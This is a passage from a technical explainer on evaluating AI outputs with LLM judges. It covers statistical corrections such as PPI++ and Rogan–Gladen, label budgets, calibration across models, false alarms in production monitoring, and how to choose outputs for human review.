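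If the judge were better, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, the margins would shrink to ±4.6 points for Rogan–Gladen, ±4.2 for plain PPI and ±3.7 for PPI++. The 200 labels would then give as much precision as about 570 labels without a judge.

Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering of the three corrections holds in general. When people label a random sample, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing, at least in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions. Fitting the accuracy and both error rates together by maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable) is equally precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained version of maximum likelihood, which can also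 allow for a judge that is better on some kinds of output than on others.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes (about 41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and a practically useless 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. But 45 votes on a close match give an interval about 24 points wide without any judge, so even PPI++ doesn't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed. The judges were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

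### How many labels a judge can save

The saving from PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the worked case, ρ² is 0.36 × 0.21 / 0.2496, or about 0.30. With m labels out of N outputs in total, the labels are worth:

Effective number of labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

With 200 labels and 1,200 outputs, this gives 268, as in the table. Grading more outputs could raise it only to 200 / (1 − 0.30), or about 287, because the correction still uses only 200 labels.

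A developer can also work backward from a target 95% margin to the number of human labels needed. If the judged outputs far outnumber the labels, that number is roughly 3.84 × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²) / margin². The table uses a true accuracy of 30% and the two judges from the worked case.

| 95% margin | Labels without a judge | With the weaker judge (ρ² = 0.30) | With the stronger judge (ρ² = 0.78) |
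|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 56 | 18 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 225 | 70 |
| ±3 points | 896 | 625 | 196 |

The smallest of these budgets are too optimistic. The formula treats λ as known, and 18 labels are too few to estimate it well.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen corrected score is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. They assume a large calibration set and unlimited judged outputs, which is the best case for the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 when the model's true accuracy is near 50%, and they must be higher when it is further from 50%. If both are 0.90, the corrected score is more precise for true accuracies between about 17% and 83%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, both must be at least about 0.93.

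They measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Predicting which answer a stranger preferred is hard, and users often disagree with each other. On AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. Judges that grade facts against a gold answer should meet it more often. The legal judge meets it, since with its error rates the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have about three quarters of the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

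Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, any unbiased correction that uses only the labels and verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels, however many outputs the judge grades.

The legal judge shows how this limit can start to apply as models improve. It agreed with people on 88% of answers from a model that was right 72% of the time. Agreement was higher than the model's accuracy, so the limit doesn't apply, and PPI++ could make each label worth up to 2.3 labels. If the judge had the same error rates on a model that was right 90% of the time, agreement would be 86%, below the model's accuracy, and each label would be worth at most 1.5. The model would give fewer wrong answers, so more of the judge's rejections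 would be of correct answers.

Dorner and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and MT-Bench. Savings exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The exception to the limit matters for factuality because judging can be much easier than answering. A model may be unable to give the date a treaty came into force but can easily check whether an answer matches a gold answer. Developers who can give the judge good evidence should therefore expect larger savings than those who must rely on what it learned in training.

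### What has to stay the same

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled and judged outputs come from different sources, even though it looks like a poor choice so far. Suppose the 200 labels in the worked case came from last month's model, which was right 30% of the time, and the developer wants to score a new model that is right 60% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the new model's outputs.

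| Method | What it assumes about the labelled and judged outputs | Estimate (true accuracy 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing about labels; the judge's two kinds of error must cancel | 66% |
| Human labels alone | Same share of correct outputs | 30% |
| Plain PPI | Same average gap between judge and people | 48% |
| PPI++ | Labels are a random sample of the same outputs | 38% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 60% |

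Plain PPI subtracts 18 points because the judge scored the old model 18 points too high, but it scores the new model only 6 points too high. PPI++ is even less accurate because it starts from the old model's 30% and adjusts only partially. Both are worse than the raw score here. Rogan–Gladen gets the right answer because the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect outputs don't depend on how many there are of each. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the accuracy of the labelled outputs from 25% to 75% and kept the accuracy of the judged ones at 50%.

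This matters for labelled sets that a developer collects once and keeps. It also lets the developer choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to include. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each, estimating the error rates, and adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. But nobody knows which outputs are correct until people have labelled them, so this works best with outputs that already have labels.

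But the assumption behind Rogan–Gladen can also fail, because a judge's error rates can change with the topic, the model or the length of its answers. A developer who knows which feature matters can measure the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correct each group's score and then combine the results. This requires enough labels in every group and doesn't help with differences nobody has noticed.

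### Using one calibration for two models

Fiedler tested what happens when the error rates do differ between models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The judges had no answer key, but Fiedler did, and so knew both models' true accuracy.

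On the biology questions, Mistral Large was a much better judge of Qwen's answers than of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, the latter being hard to distinguish from guessing. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in points.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
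| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared calibration made the error more than twice as large. When two models share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, which here is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. This judge was stricter with Gemma, so dividing by J magnified that bias. The division would have restored the part of the gap hidden by the judge's errors if the judge had treated both models alike.

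Any method that shares error rates in this way has the same problem. The smaller J is, the more a given mismatch between the models distorts the result. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw scores.

Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap three times too large, and its interval just missed the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma's lead was probably larger on those than on the rest by chance, which would explain the overestimate.

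The problem was milder in mathematics. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero, so J could plausibly have been the same for both models. The models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 8.4 points behind to 5.9 ahead. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify a shared calibration when the models are close in accuracy.

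A judge can also compare two models correctly when its scores are badly wrong. On law questions, the same judge gave Gemma 72% and Qwen 70%, while their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The difference was correct because the judge overestimated both models by almost the same amount.

These were small models, and the judge had no gold answer, so a judge with one should have a much higher J. The tests still show that labels from one model don't guarantee a valid correction for another. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. Rogan–Gladen was attractive because it reduced labeling, but this check removes part of that advantage, since the developer has to label some of the new model's outputs to find out whether the old error rates still apply. The developer can also use those labels directly in PPI++.

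### Why high agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Nearly all of the legal judge's errors were in the same direction, so its score was far off despite good agreement with the human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such errors can also put models in the wrong order. A judge with 95% agreement could score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models that are more than 10 points apart.

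They also describe a case in which a good judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and the other models correctly answer every question it does, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks each of those additional correct answers wrong because it differs from its own, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real cases are usually less extreme. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, graded ten leading models against its own answers, their ranking changed substantially but didn't reverse.

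*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) examines how using judge scores affects significance tests, and presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI corrections to these tests. When no difference exists, a significance test normally has a 5% chance of reporting one (a false positive). In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores produced false positives far more often. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement between the judge and human labels was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level many researchers would call almost perfect. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

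The likely explanation is that random disagreement with people adds noise, which makes any difference harder to detect. A judge with high agreement has less noise, so a small but consistent preference for one group is easier to mistake for a real effect. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher Cohen's kappa did reduce the false-positive rate, but in one setting the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on how much bias Arawjo built into the simulated judges, so they show that the problem can occur but don't estimate how often it does.

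Arawjo demonstrated the problem with 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had given the topics nearly equal average scores, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six LLM judges from different companies then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed with the raters' scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

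Tests on the panel's raw scores found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. These differences came from errors in the judges' scores, which were on average 0.15 points too high for essays about being busy and 0.06 points too low for essays about distance learning. With 860 essays, errors this small were enough to produce significant results. After correction with the 120 labelled essays, the topics no longer differed significantly (p = 0.31).

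Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of labelled essays. In 3.7% of them, a researcher using the corrected tests would have reported a difference, the same rate as with the human scores alone. With the raw scores, the researcher would have reached the wrong conclusion every time, because those scores don't depend on which essays people label. Arawjo deliberately chose essays whose true averages were close, and the scores measured writing quality, not factuality. But the procedure that failed was careful by current standards, with several judges, random sampling and two raters per essay.

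Arawjo also offers some rules of thumb:

- A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.
- Below a ρ² of 0.2, it is better to drop the judge and analyse the human labels alone.
- People should label at least 30 outputs for each model or condition. The package refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15.
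- The correction is necessary however high the agreement is.

By these rules, the judge in the worked case (0.30) is marginal and the legal judge (0.57) is worth using. The thresholds come from simulations, and the right cut-off for a project depends on what labels cost. The minimum of 15 labels is a safeguard for the method and does not mean that 15 are enough. In the worked case, 15 labels alone would leave a margin of about ±23 points, and 30 would leave ±16.

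If the judge matches all 30 labels, PPI makes no correction and treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs for each model, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing them. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

### What a report should state

Fiedler and Arawjo both give checklists for reporting results from LLM judges. Together, they ask for:

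- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- the raw score and the corrected one, with the name of the correction
- how many outputs people labelled, how the developer chose them, and which model wrote them
- who the labellers were, how well they agreed and how they settled disagreements
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
- ρ² and the effective number of labels
- a confidence interval for the corrected score, and which sources of chance it includes
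- for a comparison, J for each model, the difference between them, and whether the models shared a calibration

If J is low or differs between the models, the report should make a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one would defeat the purpose of correcting the score.

Most of this fits in a short paragraph, which for the worked case could read: "The judge passed 480 of 1,000 outputs (48%). Two people labelled 200 others, which we drew at random from the same model's outputs, and called 60 correct. On these, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, each ±0.08, so J was 0.60 ± 0.11. With PPI++, we estimate the model's accuracy at 30%, with a 95% interval from 24.5% to 35.5% that allows for chance in both samples. This is about as precise as an estimate from 270 human labels without a judge."

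## Deciding which outputs people should review

A corrected score estimates how many outputs are wrong but doesn't identify them. People have to read outputs to find the wrong ones, and a judge can help choose which outputs they read. How much the judge helps depends on how common hallucinations are.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs contain a hallucination, and the judge has a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.95.

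| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Hallucinated | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the 93.3% pass rate to the true accuracy, (0.933 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 98%. But it can't identify which flags are correct. Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are, and 20 of the 200 hallucinations (10%) aren't flagged.

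Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 correct outputs for every hallucination. If 20% of outputs were hallucinations, 82% of the same judge's flags would be right. At 2%, catching every hallucination would raise the share of correct flags only from 27% to 29%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 42%.

Flags like these still save a lot of work. A reviewer would read about 4 flagged outputs for each hallucination found, compared with 50 if the outputs were chosen at random.

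### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and school students, had a much worse version of this problem. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how its team rebuilt 21 LLM judges that monitor safety, tone, teaching value and output quality. Over six months, the company's judges had failed 140,000 outputs in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge didn't confirm 94% of those failures. The team made three changes:

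- **Repeated runs.** Many of the judges now grade an output up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most outputs still cost about one call.
- **A model for each judge.** The team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 according to the task.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many judges now fail only clear or pervasive problems. The old rubric for flattery failed any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

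On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right (0.6%). The new judges raised 88, of which 43 were right (49%). These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags but read all of the new ones by hand. The team also chose the new judges' settings using the same cases, so those judges may do worse on others.

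Running the judges repeatedly seems to have helped less than the rubrics did. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs and its errors are independent, all three runs would flag a correct output only about 0.01% of the time. But in an early test on three judges, including the one for factual accuracy, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%, so most of the false alarms evidently recurred. Flagging an output only when every run fails it can also let more real failures through.

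To check for this, the team assembled 570 synthetic examples of egregious failures, and the new judges caught all of them. This suggests that the judges catch obvious failures, but the team left out borderline cases and rejected settings that missed too many examples. The judge with the fewest examples had only 12, so it might catch as few as 74% of similar cases.

The results are limited evidence about hallucinations, since 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or truncated responses. The judges for factual accuracy and unsupported claims went from about 150 flags to one, and nobody labelled the unflagged cases to see what they missed. Still, false alarms can outnumber real problems in any search for rare failures, including hallucinations. Requiring a problem to be pervasive would work badly for hallucinations, because a single wrong dose in a medical summary can matter more than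 everything else in it. MagicSchool didn't apply that requirement to these two judges.

Reading the judge's reasons can also reveal false alarms with a common cause. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge of AI-written database queries. Of the 234 cases in its calibration set, 148 were faithful queries that the judge had marked unfaithful. Six recurring complaints, such as a missing row limit, accounted for 78% of these false alarms. A developer could address that kind of complaint with one line in the prompt.

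### Passing on the cases a judge is unsure about

Developers can also accept the verdicts in which a judge is confident and send the rest to people. The difficulty is choosing the threshold, because judges tend to be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set it with human labels:

1. People label a few hundred cases, and the judge gives each one a verdict and a confidence score.
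2. Starting from a very high threshold, such as 0.999, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. From that count, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. The developer lowers the threshold in steps and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and 100 labelled cases are above the threshold. With 5 disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate (at 90% confidence) is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 8, the limit is about 13%, so the threshold is not acceptable, even though the observed rate of 8% is below the target.

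Jung and colleagues tested this on people's preferences between two summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement. They started with a cheap judge and passed uncertain cases to stronger ones. The system decided 56% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. When they instead accepted every verdict to which GPT-4 assigned a probability above 0.9, GPT-4 decided 90% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

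They measured confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and checking how much the answers agreed. On Chatbot Arena, people also disagreed with each other more about the cases that the system left undecided. So some of the cases a developer sends for review will have no clear answer, and a second reviewer may be useful.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar method to factual questions, without giving the judge a gold answer. If the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still low, it leaves the case for a person (the study didn't include this last step). With a target of at most 20% errors, searching let one judge decide 82% of a set of search questions, up from 7%. But with a target of 5%, no judge decided more than 21% of any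 set, and many decided almost none. The judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones should decide more.

Overall agreement is also the wrong target when hallucinations are rare. In the 2% case, a judge that passed everything could satisfy a guarantee of 95% agreement. A developer who cares about missed hallucinations should set a limit on the share of accepted passes that are wrong, but this takes far more labels. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of accepted passes are wrong, people would have to read about 2,300 of them and find no errors.

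### Passing on the cases on which judges disagree

Another way to choose outputs for human review is to pick those on which judges disagree, which doesn't require a confidence score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used three judges from different companies to check whether AI-written reviews had caught errors planted in scientific papers. When the vote was 2–1 or confidence was low, one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the case again with the full paper. The second check reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. A person could do this check instead, and would be more independent than a judge that had already voted.

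A disagreement may also point to a problem with one judge. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges score an AI coach for dental hygiene students and found that none of the others supported one judge's hallucination flags. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, also uses disagreement to test judges without labels. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 20 of 100 outputs, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge made 10 or more errors.

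If people review only the outputs on which judges are unsure or disagree, they will miss the errors that judges make confidently and share. Rao and Callison-Burch tested systems in which a decision model passed its uncertain cases to an LLM judge. With the cheaper LLM judges, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold on the test data. This was partly because the judges shared many confident mistakes. People might not have made the same mistakes, but they would never see those cases under a rule like this.

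### Reading outputs that nobody flagged

The only way to find errors that the scorers share and make confidently is to have people read a random sample of outputs. Any other way of choosing outputs could leave out a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

Such samples find few hallucinations. In the 2% case, only 1 in about 470 passed outputs contains one, so a reviewer who reads 300 will probably find none. Finding none is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1% among the passes, or 93 missed hallucinations. MagicSchool stopped including random production cases in its tests because real failures were too rare to affect the results, and it relies on user reports to find new kinds of failure. But users can only report errors they notice, and a plausible false claim is easy to miss. A small weekly sample seems worth keeping, since 50 outputs a week add up to 2,600 a year.

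Human labels on selected outputs also need weighting before they can give an overall error rate. If the developer in the 2% case has people read every flagged output, a fifth of the passes on which a second judge disagreed, and 200 of the remaining passes, the weights need to account for the different sampling rates.

| Group | Outputs | Read by people | Hallucinations found | Estimate for the group |
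|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 670 | 670 | 180 | 180 |
| Passed, but second judge disagreed | 500 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Passed by both judges | 8,830 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 970 | 182 | 190 |

People found hallucinations in 182 of the 970 outputs they read, or 19%, which is nearly ten times the true rate. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimate of 190 hallucinations in 10,000 outputs, or 1.9%. The last group could still contain up to about 130 more, because finding none in 200 labeled outputs is consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%. If people had read only the flagged outputs, the developer would have had no estimate for the other two groups.

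Samples with equal numbers of passes and flags, such as those in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), need the same weighting. The developer should therefore record how likely each output was to be chosen and make sure every group has some chance of being chosen.

### Whether reviewers defer to the judge

Reviewers can correct a judge only if they are willing to disagree with it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only another model's explanation of the answer.

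| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted (70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people with the explanation caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers. The averages imply that they caught about 40%, compared with 74% for people with the article and 81% for those with the paragraphs.

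The experiment probably overstates how much reviewers would defer to an ordinary judge. The prompt required the model to justify each answer, so its explanations usually supported the wrong answers too, but participants expected it to assess whether each answer was correct. A judge that rejected some of those wrong answers would have misled participants less often.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar effect when 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions didn't work faster, but they felt more confident and largely adopted the suggestions. LLMs then appeared to perform better when evaluated against these labels. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a date, so the effect may be smaller for factual grading.

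Even a moderate effect would distort calibration. If a judge is wrong on 10 of 100 outputs and reviewers accept half of those mistakes, the judge will appear 95% accurate, and the correction to its score will be too small. Dietz (2026) warns about this in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and prefers to have people make the judgements while the LLM only matches equivalent statements across responses.

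Reviewers who know that their queue contains only flagged outputs can infer the verdict, even if the developer hides it until they have saved a label. Mixing in the random sample of passes solves this. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest planting wrong labels to test whether reviewers notice them, which would be useful in any process that shows the verdict.

### When to label again

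Human labels describe a particular set of outputs, and the error rates a developer calculates from them depend on both those outputs and the judge. Some changes therefore require more new labels than others.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge version or prompt | Regrade the labelled outputs and recalculate the error rates; label new ones if the old ones helped to write the prompt |
| New model under test | Label a random sample of its outputs |
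| New kind of question, document or language | Label a sample of that kind and report it separately |
| New labelling rule or corrected gold answers | Relabel the affected outputs |

A new judge version can change the scores. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind one judge lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline in accuracy.

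Evidence is mixed on whether calibration carries over to a new model. Jung and colleagues' thresholds still met their targets when the labelled and test outputs came from different models, but Fiedler found that the same judge's J could differ greatly between two models. Labelling a fresh sample from the new model is safer, especially if it writes in a different style.

Some changes don't require new thresholds. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the error rates below their targets.

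A change in the share of outputs that a judge flags can give an early warning, but it doesn't show what caused the change. In the 2% case, the judge flags 6.7% of outputs. That share would rise to 8.4% if hallucinations doubled to 4%, or if they stayed at 2% but the judge's specificity fell from 0.95 to about 0.93. People could tell these apart by reviewing 100 of the outputs flagged after the rise, because about 43 flags would be right if hallucinations had doubled and about 21 if specificity had fallen.
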